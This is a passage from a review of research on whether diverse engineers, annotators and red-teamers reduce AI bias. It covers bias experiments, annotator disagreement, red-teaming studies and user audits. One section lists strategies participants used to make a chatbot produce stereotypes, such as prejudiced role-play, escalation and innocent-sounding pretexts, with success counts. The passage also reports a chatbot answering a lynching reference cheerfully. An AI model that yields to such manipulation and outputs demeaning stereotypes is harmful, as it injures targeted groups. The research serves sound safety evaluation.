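Cowgill and colleagues found that women and men built about equally biased programs, but that errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men's programs tended to share errors, while a woman's program was about as good as a man's but had errors uncorrelated with his. Combining a man's and a woman's predictions gave better results than combining two men's, as expected from the averaging formula in the previous section.

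The technology news site VentureBeat first covered the study under a headline calling white men the worst at reducing bias. It later changed the headline and text and added a note that it had misinterpreted the findings. The old wording survives only in the article's web address. People whose errors coincide do not necessarily make worse errors, though it is natural to assume they do. An invented example with four candidates illustrates this. The figures are the number of points by which each prediction is too high or too low.

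| Predictions | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | 10 |
| Second man | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | 10 |
| Woman | +10 | +10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Average of the two men | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | 10 |
| Average of the first man and the woman | +10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 5 |

All three are equally inaccurate when they work alone. The mixed pair does better only because some of the man's and woman's errors cancel out, so they benefit equally from each other's predictions.

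The corrected article still concludes that more diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases". But Cowgill and colleagues report a benefit in predictive performance, not fairness. Averaging two programs' predictions does not remove a bias that both programs share. A mixed pair would therefore have a smaller error gap than two men only if women's programs were less biased than men's, which the researchers found no evidence for, or if the two programs were biased in opposite directions.

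The pairs were also hypothetical. With 400 engineers, a researcher can calculate the average predictions of 79,800 different pairs, but could seat only 200 pairs together at once. Calculating averages is therefore far easier than observing real teams, but it leaves out anything team members might say to each other.

It is also unclear why the men's errors were correlated. Similar training or interests may have led them to approach the problem in similar ways, or some students may have worked together. The researchers adapted the homework to deal with cheating, but if some students still shared work, mostly with others of their own gender, that could have correlated the errors within each gender. The public version of the plan does not mention correlated errors, so this result needs a repeat experiment more than the planned comparison of men with other engineers does.

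### What a fixed task leaves out

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that the experiment ruled out most of the ways diversity could reduce bias. The researchers had already decided what to predict, which details about the candidates to use, and to judge the predictions by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and real scores. The engineers also saw the candidate details under disguised names. A woman who knows from experience how career breaks affect women's job applications can do little with that knowledge if she can't tell which column records them. Because everyone worked alone, no one could ask a colleague to justify a choice.

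They accept that many engineers work under similar restrictions and have little say over which problem they solve. But they expect diversity to help mainly with complex or open-ended work, so a null result on this task does not surprise them.

This is a good objection to using the experiment as evidence against diverse teams, but it does much less to defend the claim about individuals. If women and minority engineers can reduce bias only when they help choose the target, the data or the measure of success, hiring them into jobs where others have made those choices will change little. The objection also does not show that diverse teams do better on open-ended work. To test that, researchers would have to give mixed and uniform teams a loosely defined problem and compare the resulting models.

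### Deciding which records look wrong

Before building a model, practitioners usually have to clean the data by deciding which records contain errors, which gaps to fill and which entries are duplicates. The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment started with a prepared sample, so it provides little evidence about this step. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (AbdElazim, Islam and Milani, 2026) studied how people make these decisions by giving 51 people, mostly in technical jobs, small tables of invented records based on the Canadian census. The typical participant spent 44% of their data work on cleaning.

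In the first exercise, participants had to flag any record that looked wrong, and two of the records were unusual but valid. The researchers had in mind cases such as a high earner without a degree or a woman in construction. Of the 51 participants, 31 flagged at least one of the valid records, and most were confident about it. If practitioners regularly delete women in male-dominated jobs as probable mistakes, a hiring model will have fewer examples of women who succeed in those jobs. People cleaning data can therefore create the kind of skewed sample that Cowgill and colleagues gave their control group.

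In another exercise, participants had to decide whether two records, under the names Li Wei and Wei Li, belonged to the same person. Both people were of Chinese ethnicity, with incomes of $72,000 and $71,000. One was an HR manager and the other a "people operations lead". The intended answer was that they were different people, but 24 of the 51 participants merged them. Merging real people's records could give someone another person's employment or credit history, and it would affect some ethnic groups more than others if their names are unfamiliar to the person cleaning the data. AbdElazim and colleagues treat the merges as clear errors, which seems too harsh, because the jobs and incomes are so similar that a careful person might well suspect a duplicate.

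Participants made other questionable decisions that had less to do with social groups:

- 29 of 51 flagged a valid entry that differed only in its formatting, such as an income without a dollar sign.
- 34 of 51 left a volunteer's missing income blank, although zero was a reasonable value.
- Of the 46 who changed a decision after seeing an expert's flags, 31 moved towards the expert.
- Only 5 of 51 changed their answer to match a computer's implausible suggestion.

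The researchers compared participants by seniority, role and working habits, but reported no comparison by gender or age. More senior participants showed more bias on most of the measures. People who usually worked with others were more likely to merge the two names and to leave the income blank than people who usually worked alone. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and neither result shows that seniority or teamwork causes bias. Only 12 participants described their work as mostly collaborative, and everyone answered the survey individually.

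Knowing about fairness did not seem to help participants much. About 55% had received formal training in ethics or fairness, and another 39% had learned about it informally, yet most still flagged a valid record because it was unusual. The study had no comparable untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat. The researchers also did not train any models on the cleaned data, so it is unclear how much these decisions would affect a model's bias.

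### Choosing between a fair model and a profitable one

Teams often have to choose between fairer and more accurate versions of a model. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) studied how members of the public make such choices. They recruited 1,347 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,326, including 599 women and 608 men. In each of 48 rounds, participants saw the past returns of two investment models and decided which to trust with their money. One model gave women and men the same return, while the other favoured one gender but paid more on average. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, and the other 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%.

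Women chose the fair model 48.7% of the time and men 35.9%. But the choices also depended on who would benefit and on whether participants were investing for themselves or for a client of unknown gender.

| Investing for | The biased model favoured | Women choosing the fair model | Men choosing the fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | the participant's own gender | 26.1% | 17.3% |
| Themselves | the other gender | 68.5% | 49.6% |
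| A client | the participant's own gender | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| A client | the other gender | 58.4% | 41.7% |

Women chose the fair model more often than men in every row of the table, but when participants invested for themselves, self-interest mattered more than gender. Men who would lose from the bias chose the fair model almost twice as often as women who would gain from it. Women were also less willing to accept bias that favored the other gender. In some rounds, both models paid the participant's own gender the same, but the biased model paid the other gender more. Men chose the biased model in 69.3% of these rounds and women in 41.4%.

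Participants who did well on three questions testing quantitative reasoning chose the fair model less often. If the same is true of engineers, who are likely to do well on such questions, they may care less about the fair model than the public does. Women's explanations mentioned the difference between the two genders' returns more often than men's did. Age had a negligible effect.

These results offer some support for including people whom a model could harm when a team decides which version to release. They don't contradict the finding that women and men write equally biased code, because the tasks were very different. Gaba and colleagues showed investors the returns for women and men and asked them only to choose, while Cowgill and colleagues' engineers had to find and correct the bias themselves. Gender may affect how people respond to a disparity they can see more than it affects their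 ability to find or remove one, which would explain both results. But this is a guess, because the participants came from different populations and none of the investors built anything.

How a team presents its results may also affect which model it chooses. In the main experiment, participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw a bar chart, a bigger gap than the one between women and men. But that gap did not hold up in a second experiment with 410 participants and a wider range of texts and charts, where people chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). In a further experiment, people avoided a model labeled "biased" even when it was the fairer one, so a mistaken label could lead even well-meaning reviewers to approve the less fair model.

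### Wanting to correct bias

An engineer who notices bias may still think that correcting it is someone else's job. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) tested in *'It wasn't me'* whether a short text could change this attitude. They recruited 263 programmers living in the United States for a five-minute online survey and randomly assigned each to read one of two texts. Both claimed to describe a consensus among leading AI experts. One said that programmers should concentrate on technical work and leave bias to specialist teams, managers and governments. The other said that programmers share the responsibility for making AI fair, because machines are human creations and cannot be held to account.

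The programmers then rated their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. One was a promise to speak up for minority groups who experience discrimination. Those who had read that programmers share responsibility averaged 5.36 for their intention to correct bias, compared with 4.72 for those who had read that it was not their job. The difference of 0.39 standard deviations is small to moderate.

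Almost all of the difference came from programmers who were less committed to equality between groups. Román Almánzar and colleagues measured this attitude with four statements, such as "It is unjust to try to make groups equal", and split the sample at the median.

| Attitude to equality between groups | Text that denied responsibility | Text that assigned responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Less supportive | 3.71 | 5.02 |
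| More supportive | 5.61 | 5.70 |

Supporters of equality intended to correct bias whichever text they read. Among other participants, the text made a difference of 1.31 points, but even those who had read that they were responsible scored below the supporters. Overall, intentions differed more by attitude than by text. However, the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and they measured attitudes after participants had read the texts, which may have influenced the answers.

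Gender did not significantly change the effect of the texts (p = 0.467), but the test was weak because only 59 of the programmers were women. By a rough calculation like the earlier one, the effects on women and men would have had to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, twice the overall effect, for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The test also covered only how women and men responded to the texts, so their intentions may still have differed in strength. Women were on average more supportive of equality between groups, scoring 2.00 on a scale of opposition to it, compared with 3.19 for men. An employer who wants people willing to correct bias would therefore do better to look at applicants' attitudes and past work than to infer these from gender.

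Because no group read a neutral text, the survey can't show whether reading about responsibility strengthened people's intentions, whether being told that bias was not their job weakened them, or both. If the main effect was discouragement, managers could do more good by not telling engineers to stick to technical work than by making speeches about ethics. The programmers had also just read what experts supposedly thought they should do, so they may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted.

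More importantly, the survey measured intentions. None of the programmers had to find a fault, spend time fixing it or ask a manager to delay a release. The closest evidence on how such an appeal affects an actual model comes from Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, in which a reminder about bias made the engineers' programs more accurate but did little to reduce their bias.

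## Studies of annotators, red-teamers and user auditors

Engineers build a model, but other people supply many of the judgements it depends on. Annotators' ratings become the labels a model learns from and the test scores a company looks at before releasing it. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful outputs, which gives developers a list of faults to fix, and users sometimes add to that list by testing a product. Even if women and men write equally biased code, as Cowgill and colleagues' experiment suggests, changing who makes these judgements could still change the model, because its engineers would be working from different labels and lists of faults.

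Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which someone suggested to a chatbot that they look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. But 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. A majority vote of only the Black raters would have labelled the conversation unsafe, but a vote of only the white raters would not.

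Homan and colleagues picked this conversation from a set of 1,340 as an illustration, so its racial gap is probably larger than usual. The gaps by age and gender were smaller. The conversation was called unsafe by 67% of raters from Generation X or older and 55% of those from Generation Z, and by 61% of women and 55% of men. With so few raters, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

### How much of the disagreement demographics explain

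DICES is a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe recruiting 123 Americans for one part of the collection, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of ethnicity and age group. They dropped 19 people for careless work, and the remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations in that part on 16 safety questions. A rating counted as unsafe if the answer to any question was "yes". About a third of the ratings were unsafe and just over 60% were safe.

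In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their verdict differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of them. In 30%, the experts labelled the conversation unsafe and the majority labelled it safe. The experts knew the safety rules better, since they write the guidelines for raters. Majority voting may also have contributed to the disagreement, because it counts a conversation as safe even when 40% of raters label it unsafe.

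Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with those of a second group in the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters. They found that ethnicity, gender and age mattered mostly in combination. South Asian and East Asian women, for example, rated conversations differently than one would expect from their ethnicity and gender separately. Indigenous raters reacted especially strongly to more harmful conversations, but only ten raters were Indigenous.

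In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the disagreement about a given text was associated with any one demographic attribute. The highest share was 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (a collection of rated Reddit comments) and 6.2% in D3CODE (online comments rated by people in several countries). Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Raters overall agreed 63% to 71% of the time.

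Even a small percentage can go with a large gap between groups. If two equally large groups give yes-or-no ratings, the share of the variation that membership explains is

(gap ÷ 2)² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of all raters who say yes. Suppose 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other call a comment offensive. The gap is 0.25 and *p* is 0.5, so membership explains 0.0156 ÷ 0.25, or about 6%. Two people from the same group agree 53% of the time and two people from different groups 47%, so knowing someone's group says little about how that person will vote. But 25 raters from the first group would call the comment offensive by majority vote about 90% of the time, and 25 from the second group only about 10% of the time. With panels of three, the figures are 68% and 32%. Larger panels average out individual quirks and leave the difference between the groups.

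Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave language models the raters' demographic profiles. The models they trained predicted individual ratings no better, and slightly worse in some versions, but they estimated more accurately what raters as a whole would think. In the best version, the mean squared error of those estimates fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

### Why a profile is a poor guide to one person

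In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individual people would rate texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. Their data contained 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. Adding a rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education to the model's input improved its predictions somewhat if it had already been trained on other ratings by that person. Using only the rater's ID number helped much more, and adding the demographic details to the ID made little further difference.

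For raters the model had not seen before, demographic details gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the details had seemed useful earlier mainly because some raters had a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her, and the model can learn her rating habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

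In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), researchers also predicted individual ratings well without demographic data. But they could guess raters' race and gender from their answers to other survey questions far better than chance, and adding these guesses improved the predictions further. Accurate predictions without demographic data therefore don't show that demographics are irrelevant.

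Some people rate everything harshly, and some texts offend almost everyone. An analysis that ignores this can mistake a few harsh raters for a group difference. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, accounted for both when they analysed more than 205,000 ratings from four collections of harmful language. In POPQUORN and a collection of hate speech, no demographic attribute had a clear effect by itself. In D3CODE, only how much raters valued protecting vulnerable people from harm had a consistent effect of its own. In the fourth collection, the consistent effects came from whether raters thought a comment should be removed and whether they minded seeing it, though both measure nearly the same thing as the rating.

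Maurer and colleagues did find that some groups reacted differently to particular texts. Hateful words affected older raters' judgements of the Reddit comments more than younger raters'. In the hate speech collection, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, but older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Women also appeared to rate comments containing slurs related to prostitution more harshly. These findings do not suggest that younger people generally see more harm.

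These effects may not be very stable. When Maurer and colleagues split D3CODE's raters into two random halves, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. Their method pushes small effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest demographic differences.

### Matching testers to the group concerned

If groups differ mainly over certain texts, a company could ask women to judge abuse of women and Black people to judge racism against Black people. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this matching at Google DeepMind. They had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations and 286 people annotate the results. Many participants did both, and all lived in the United States.

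Software generated each red-teamer's instructions from a template. The instructions specified which rule to try to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to push and what kind of use to imitate. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a target group defined by ethnicity, gender or both (Black women, for example). Half the attacks on each group were meant to come from its own members and half from outsiders.

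Two annotators then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, using a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Annotators normally belonged to the group that the attack targeted, but Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from people outside that group for comparison.

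| What was compared | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotators: stereotypes rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Red-teamers: attack broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Red-teamers: attack broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Members of the target group were more likely than outsiders to say that the chatbot had produced hate speech. For stereotypes, the gap could be due to chance. With the two rules combined, members reported a violation in 45% of cases. The paper gives the outsiders' combined figure as 30% in its text but 38% or 39% in its tables, and even the higher figures are below the outsiders' rate for each rule separately. The result for hate speech alone is therefore safer to rely on.

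Members also seemed to flag indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes more often than outsiders did. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more willing to excuse an answer because it came with a disclaimer. These impressions come from reading a sample of the explanations, so they are more tentative than the percentages.

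Members had no clear advantage as red-teamers. Their attacks broke the targeted rule slightly less often than outsiders' attacks and broke at least one rule slightly more often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Members judged hate speech differently from outsiders, but Weidinger and colleagues did not find that they were better at eliciting it, so the study only partly supports the claim that diverse teams notice more bias. The researchers had given everyone detailed instructions, which may have reduced any advantage members had from knowing what kinds of abuse to try.

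Annotators who flag more content are also not necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the targets of hate speech have the most legitimate say in what counts as hateful. That principle is reasonable, but it is a decision about whose view should prevail, and a higher rate of flagging can't prove it right.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 Americans to rate the harm in 6,822 short posts written by language models, each mentioning one of eight groups. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, usually because outsiders saw harm where members did not, particularly in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. But in posts about Asian people, Asian raters more often saw harm that outsiders missed.

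The studies may have reached opposite results because they asked different questions. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it mentioned, so outsiders had to guess how that group would feel and may have been overly cautious. Weidinger and colleagues asked whether a chatbot had broken a rule. Ordinary disagreement between small panels also accounts for some of the 27.5%. If 70% of a group finds a post toxic, two panels of three people from that group will reach different majority verdicts about a third of the time.

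Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether these disagreements affect a finished model by training the same language model on labels from different people. They measured each version's accuracy on 669 posts, treating members' ratings as correct.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labels from any group. The model trained on members' labels scored 2.9 points higher than the one trained on outsiders' labels, a difference of about 19 of the 669 posts. It scored only 0.3 points higher than the one trained on mixed labels, or about two posts. The test also favoured members' labels, because members had supplied the answers counted as correct. The make-up of an annotation panel can therefore change a model, but the effect here was modest, and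 a mixed panel gave almost all of the benefit.

### Testing for bias against one's own group

Matching means that people spend hours reading, and sometimes provoking, abuse of people like themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines what this was like for 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, called *jibangdae*, whose graduates can face discrimination in hiring, dating and marriage.

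Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about such graduates. Kim and colleagues supplied templates for several kinds of attack, and participants filled them in with situations they had experienced, heard about or feared. For example, a private tutor had learned that parents in one area usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to play a parent interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate for a tutoring job and then disparaging the graduate to a friend. Another participant asked for a list of belittling remarks so that a friend could prepare to meet a snobbish acquaintance.

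| Strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Give the chatbot a prejudiced character to play | 37 | 26 |
| State a prejudice as fact and invite agreement | 25 | 17 |
| Ask for a "factual" report of what people think | 16 | 7 |
| Describe a scene in which discrimination occurs | 11 | 9 |
| Push for harsher language as the conversation continues | 9 | 9 |
| Give a harmless-sounding reason for the request | 6 | 6 |

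Participants made 82 attempts, some of which combined strategies, and judged 52 of them successful. The two perfect scores are based on few attempts, and people probably pushed for harsher language mainly when an attack was already working. Participants also used their own reactions as a guide, asking more about a point when a reply hurt in a familiar way. They often objected to answers that an outsider might consider harmless, such as advice to overcome discrimination through personal effort, because these treated the discrimination as normal.

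The work harmed participants psychologically. Kim and colleagues gave them questionnaires before and after the task, and expressed each average change as a multiple of the standard deviation of the individual changes. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations and negative feelings by 1.00, both large effects. Participants became more conscious of the stigma against them (0.71), and their regard for their own group fell (0.47). Their self-esteem as individuals and their positive feelings did not change significantly.

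Five of the 20 participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These included a pounding heart, shame and a sense that the chatbot's insults might be true. One participant said it felt as if the whole world were speaking, because the chatbot had learned from society. No one reported lasting distress, but the researchers had excluded applicants who seemed at risk of a traumatic reaction, and a psychologist had helped design the safeguards. A company that gave its staff the same work without these precautions could do more harm.

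Most participants nonetheless valued the experience, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. Some were proud when an attack succeeded, even though the AI's answer upset them. In interviews, participants described themselves as experts on the prejudice they had faced and said they were protecting other people from it. They also said they now trusted AI less and felt more confident challenging it. All of them had volunteered, so people assigned to the task by an employer might feel less in control.

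Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders. Participants believed that their background helped them ask better questions, but graduates of prestigious universities might have found just as many faults, especially with the same templates. For the same reason, it is unclear how much of the distress came from attacks on the participants' own group and how much anyone would feel after 45 minutes of abusive text. Group members had no clear advantage as attackers in Weidinger and colleagues' experiment, so a company should not assume that asking people to attack their own group, which may well upset them, will find more faults.

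### When ordinary users find the bias

An audit repeatedly tests a system with chosen inputs to see how its outputs differ between groups. Specialists run most formal audits, but ordinary users, including teenagers in some studies, can run informal ones on products they already use. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) examined 17,984 tweets about four such user audits, including one of Twitter itself.

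Twitter used an algorithm to crop large photos for previews. In September 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and noticed that the preview seemed to favour his own face even when he reversed their positions. Other users ran tests. Some made images with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell at the other, far enough apart that the preview could show only one face. The preview appeared to favour McConnell in either position.

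Swapping the faces ruled out the possibility that the algorithm simply preferred the top of an image. But a single pair of photos can't rule out differences in lighting or expression, so the users' examples gave reason to suspect bias more than they measured it. Researchers then measured differences by race and gender in a larger analysis. Twitter apologised, and in May 2021 it removed the algorithm and let users see how their pictures would appear before posting. Its own experts had either missed the problem or left it in place until users made it public.

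Madland was not in the group that the crop disadvantaged. He noticed the bias because a photo he posted happened to reveal it, and the evidence grew because many other people tried photos of their own. Users' advantage over a small team of experts may therefore come as much from their numbers and the varied ways they use a system as from their demographics.

Li and colleagues found that users proposed explanations, collected evidence, publicized the faults, supplied context and expressed outrage. They think publicity and outrage were especially important in getting companies to respond. At least three of the four cases led to some change, but the researchers had chosen cases that attracted a lot of attention. Users who find a similar fault but have few followers may get no response.

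### Do findings about testers apply to engineers?

A company can ask 25 members of a group to rate the texts that concern them, but an engineering team may have only one member of that group, or none. In the earlier example of two groups, where the attribute explains about 6% of the variation, replacing one person from the second group with one from the first raises the chance that the person in that position calls the comment offensive from 37.5% to 62.5%. If the attribute explains 1.7%, the most that Wang and colleagues found in DICES, the chance rises only from about 43% to 57%. The demographic make-up of a small team therefore only weakly predicts what its members will notice.

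Judging a model's outputs is also a different task from reducing its bias. In the earlier experiments, women and men responded differently to a disparity they could see, but women had no detectable advantage at correcting one. Weidinger and colleagues' results fit that pattern, since group members judged hate speech differently but were not clearly better at provoking it. A direct test would have the same engineers rate a model's outputs and then try to reduce its bias.

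Engineers can affect the labels through how they manage annotators. Engineers from affected groups might be quicker to recruit matched raters or to question a majority vote, but these studies did not test that. A company can recruit a mixed panel of annotators without first making its engineering team more diverse.

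## Interviews and surveys inside AI teams

In experiments with engineers and annotators, researchers usually choose the task, the data and the measure of success in advance. Interviews can show how real teams make those choices and what happens after someone notices a problem. However, they rely on what practitioners remember and believe, and don't measure how biased the finished models are.

### Six ways practitioners say diversity helps

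The most direct evidence on team diversity and AI bias comes from a large software company in Brazil and Portugal. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) questioned 25 people who worked on four AI projects there. The projects were a sign language translator, facial recognition developed with a cosmetics company, predictive models for an oil and gas company, and language models for education. The researchers interviewed the participants in June and early July 2024, except for three who answered in writing.

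From the answers, the researchers identified six roles that diversity played in the projects.

| Role of diversity | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Spotting bias from more perspectives | A deaf colleague's presence led a team to rethink its interaction design. Mixed-gender teams spotted defaults based on men's experiences. |
| Encouraging empathy | Colleagues from other backgrounds made developers think about people whom a system might hurt, not only about deadlines and technical results. |
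| Addressing systemic discrimination | A team without racial diversity could be slow to realise that computer vision often handles dark skin badly. |
| Making decisions more inclusive | A team planned early on to include people with reduced mobility or visible conditions, which one participant said led to fairer training data. |
| Combining expertise on complicated problems | A team revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin. |
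| Guarding against bias throughout a project | Fairness reviews had more substance when the reviewers had varied experiences. |

The deaf colleague is the most convincing example, because participants described a change in how a team worked. One said that having someone from the deaf community on the project had changed it completely. Another thought that without deaf people's involvement, the team would have had to spend a lot of effort and money on understanding the problem. They were probably talking about the sign language translator, in which case the colleague knew things the task required that hearing developers did not know. This fits the cognitive pathway and is a good reason to involve people who share the experiences of a product's users. It is not a reason to expect the same person to reduce gender bias in a lending model. The team might have learned as much by consulting deaf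 users without hiring any.

Many of the other statements are about what might happen. For example, one participant said that an all-white team might not include anyone sensitive enough to notice racial bias. Of the 25 participants, 20 were white, four were mixed-race and one was Black, so most of the comments about race were probably guesses about what other people would notice.

The way the researchers collected answers may also have made diversity sound more helpful than it was. Participants volunteered, some after a colleague recommended them. The interviewers knew the participants' identities and asked them directly about team diversity and bias. De Souza Santos and colleagues say they worded the questions neutrally but acknowledge that people may have given socially acceptable answers. Nobody reported conflict or tension in a diverse team, although researchers using other methods have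 found both. The researchers had no uniform teams for comparison and did not test any of the models for bias.

The amount of interview material is also unclear. According to the paper, interviews lasted between 23 and 42 minutes and produced 4 hours and 49 minutes of audio. But if 22 people gave interviews of at least 23 minutes each, the total would be at least 506 minutes, or almost eight and a half hours. The reported audio is long enough for at most 12 such interviews. The total may be a mistake, since the researchers also report 504 pages of transcripts, which suggests longer recordings.

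### A uniform team as a warning sign

Programmers use the term "code smell" for a pattern, such as the same code copied into several places, that is not itself a fault but suggests trouble later. In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, published in August 2026, de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026) extend the idea to six warning signs of bias:

- simplified training conditions, such as photos of people against a plain background for a system that may have to work in a crowded shopping centre
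- unbalanced data
- unsuitable measures of performance
- unsystematic testing
- too little thought about how users differ
- a development team whose members have similar backgrounds

One participant explained that accuracy can hide a fault when the data is unbalanced, because a model can be 90% accurate and still get every member of one class wrong. For example, if 90 of every 100 records belong to the same class, a model that always predicts that class will be right 90% of the time.

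The list probably comes from the same interviews as the six roles of diversity. Both papers describe 25 people interviewed over the same five weeks, with identical breakdowns by gender, job and ethnicity, and some of the quotations are almost the same. The bias smells paper should therefore not count as a second study reaching the same conclusion. It also gives different figures for the interviews, which it says lasted 17 to 35 minutes each and produced about six hours of audio. Those figures are consistent only if almost every interview was close to the minimum length.

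For the bias smells paper, de Souza Santos and colleagues also read discussions in two of the company's online chat groups, with 77 and 30 members, and testing documents from the oil and gas project. These sources add some support for the technical warning signs, but the examples of problems in uniform teams are all quotations from interviews. The main questions in the interview guide cover signs of bias, shortcuts and fixes, and none mentions the team's make-up. Participants' views on diversity would carry more weight if they had raised the subject unprompted, but the researchers say in the earlier paper that they invited people to reflect on how diversity affects bias.

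The researchers stress that a warning sign is only a reason to look more closely. The make-up of a team is a less direct clue than the project's data and tests. Anyone with access to the project can check whether the data are balanced or whether the tests cover different kinds of users.

### Whom practitioners turn to for help

Practitioners may talk less about demographic diversity when the questions are more general. *What Do AI/ML Practitioners Think About AI/ML Bias?* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 22 practitioners, 13 of them in Australia, about how they understood bias and who or what helped them reduce it.

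| Source of help | Participants who named it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues in other roles, such as lawyers, senior engineers and testers | 8 |
| Experts in the subject, such as doctors | 7 |
| Practitioners' own skills and good practice | 3 |
| Feedback from users | 2 |

One engineer with no medical background said that bias could come from factors the engineer had never thought about, so the team asked doctors and professors. Like the deaf colleague in Brazil, these advisers knew something the developers did not, but their knowledge came from their work. Pant and colleagues do not report that anyone named a colleague's gender or ethnicity as a source of help.

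This is weak evidence that demographic diversity does not help. The article is short, 17 of the 22 participants were men, and people may not think of a colleague's background as a resource. Still, the article suggests that the answers in Brazil and Portugal depended partly on the questions. It also fits the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues, in which job-related diversity was linked slightly more strongly to team performance than demographic diversity was.

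### Noticing a problem and writing fairer code

Practitioners say that diversity helps them notice problems, but Cowgill and colleagues did not detect an advantage from it in finished code. Both could be right, because a deaf colleague who changes how people interact with a translator is influencing a design decision, and the engineers in the experiment had no such decisions to make.

Comparing code by its author's gender could also miss a benefit that spreads through a team. Suppose a woman points out in a meeting that the training data contain too few women with high scores, and everyone then corrects for it. The men's code becomes less biased along with hers, so a researcher comparing the two would find no difference, even though the men might not have made the correction without her.

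But interviewees would say much the same things if diversity had little effect. People who believe in its benefits are more likely to remember a time when a colleague's background helped than one when an ordinary test revealed the same fault. They also rarely learn what a different team would have noticed. Many software teams use fault-tracking systems that could provide better evidence, since they often record who reported each fault and when it was fixed. Researchers could compare these records across many teams to check whether mixed teams found more bias or found it earlier, without relying on anyone's memory.

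### Missing definitions and missing data

A team can overlook bias because its members do not know what to look for. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. They did not mention fairness in their invitations, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it.

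Several participants initially confused fairness with accuracy. One said a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, and another said he had never heard of fairness before. Most gave better answers after some discussion, so the interviews may have made participants seem more aware of fairness than they were at work.

| What participants described | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
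| No technique for promoting fairness | 11 |
| Little or no evaluation of fairness | 12 |
| General measures such as accuracy in place of fairness measures | 11 |
| Specific fairness measures for groups or individuals | 3 |
| No official record of fairness requirements | 10 |

Only three of the 26 used measures designed to reveal unfairness, so many of the others would have had no figures to confirm a colleague's suspicion of bias. Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences in these practices by role, seniority or region, though such differences could easily go undetected in a sample of 26. They do not report a comparison of women and men.

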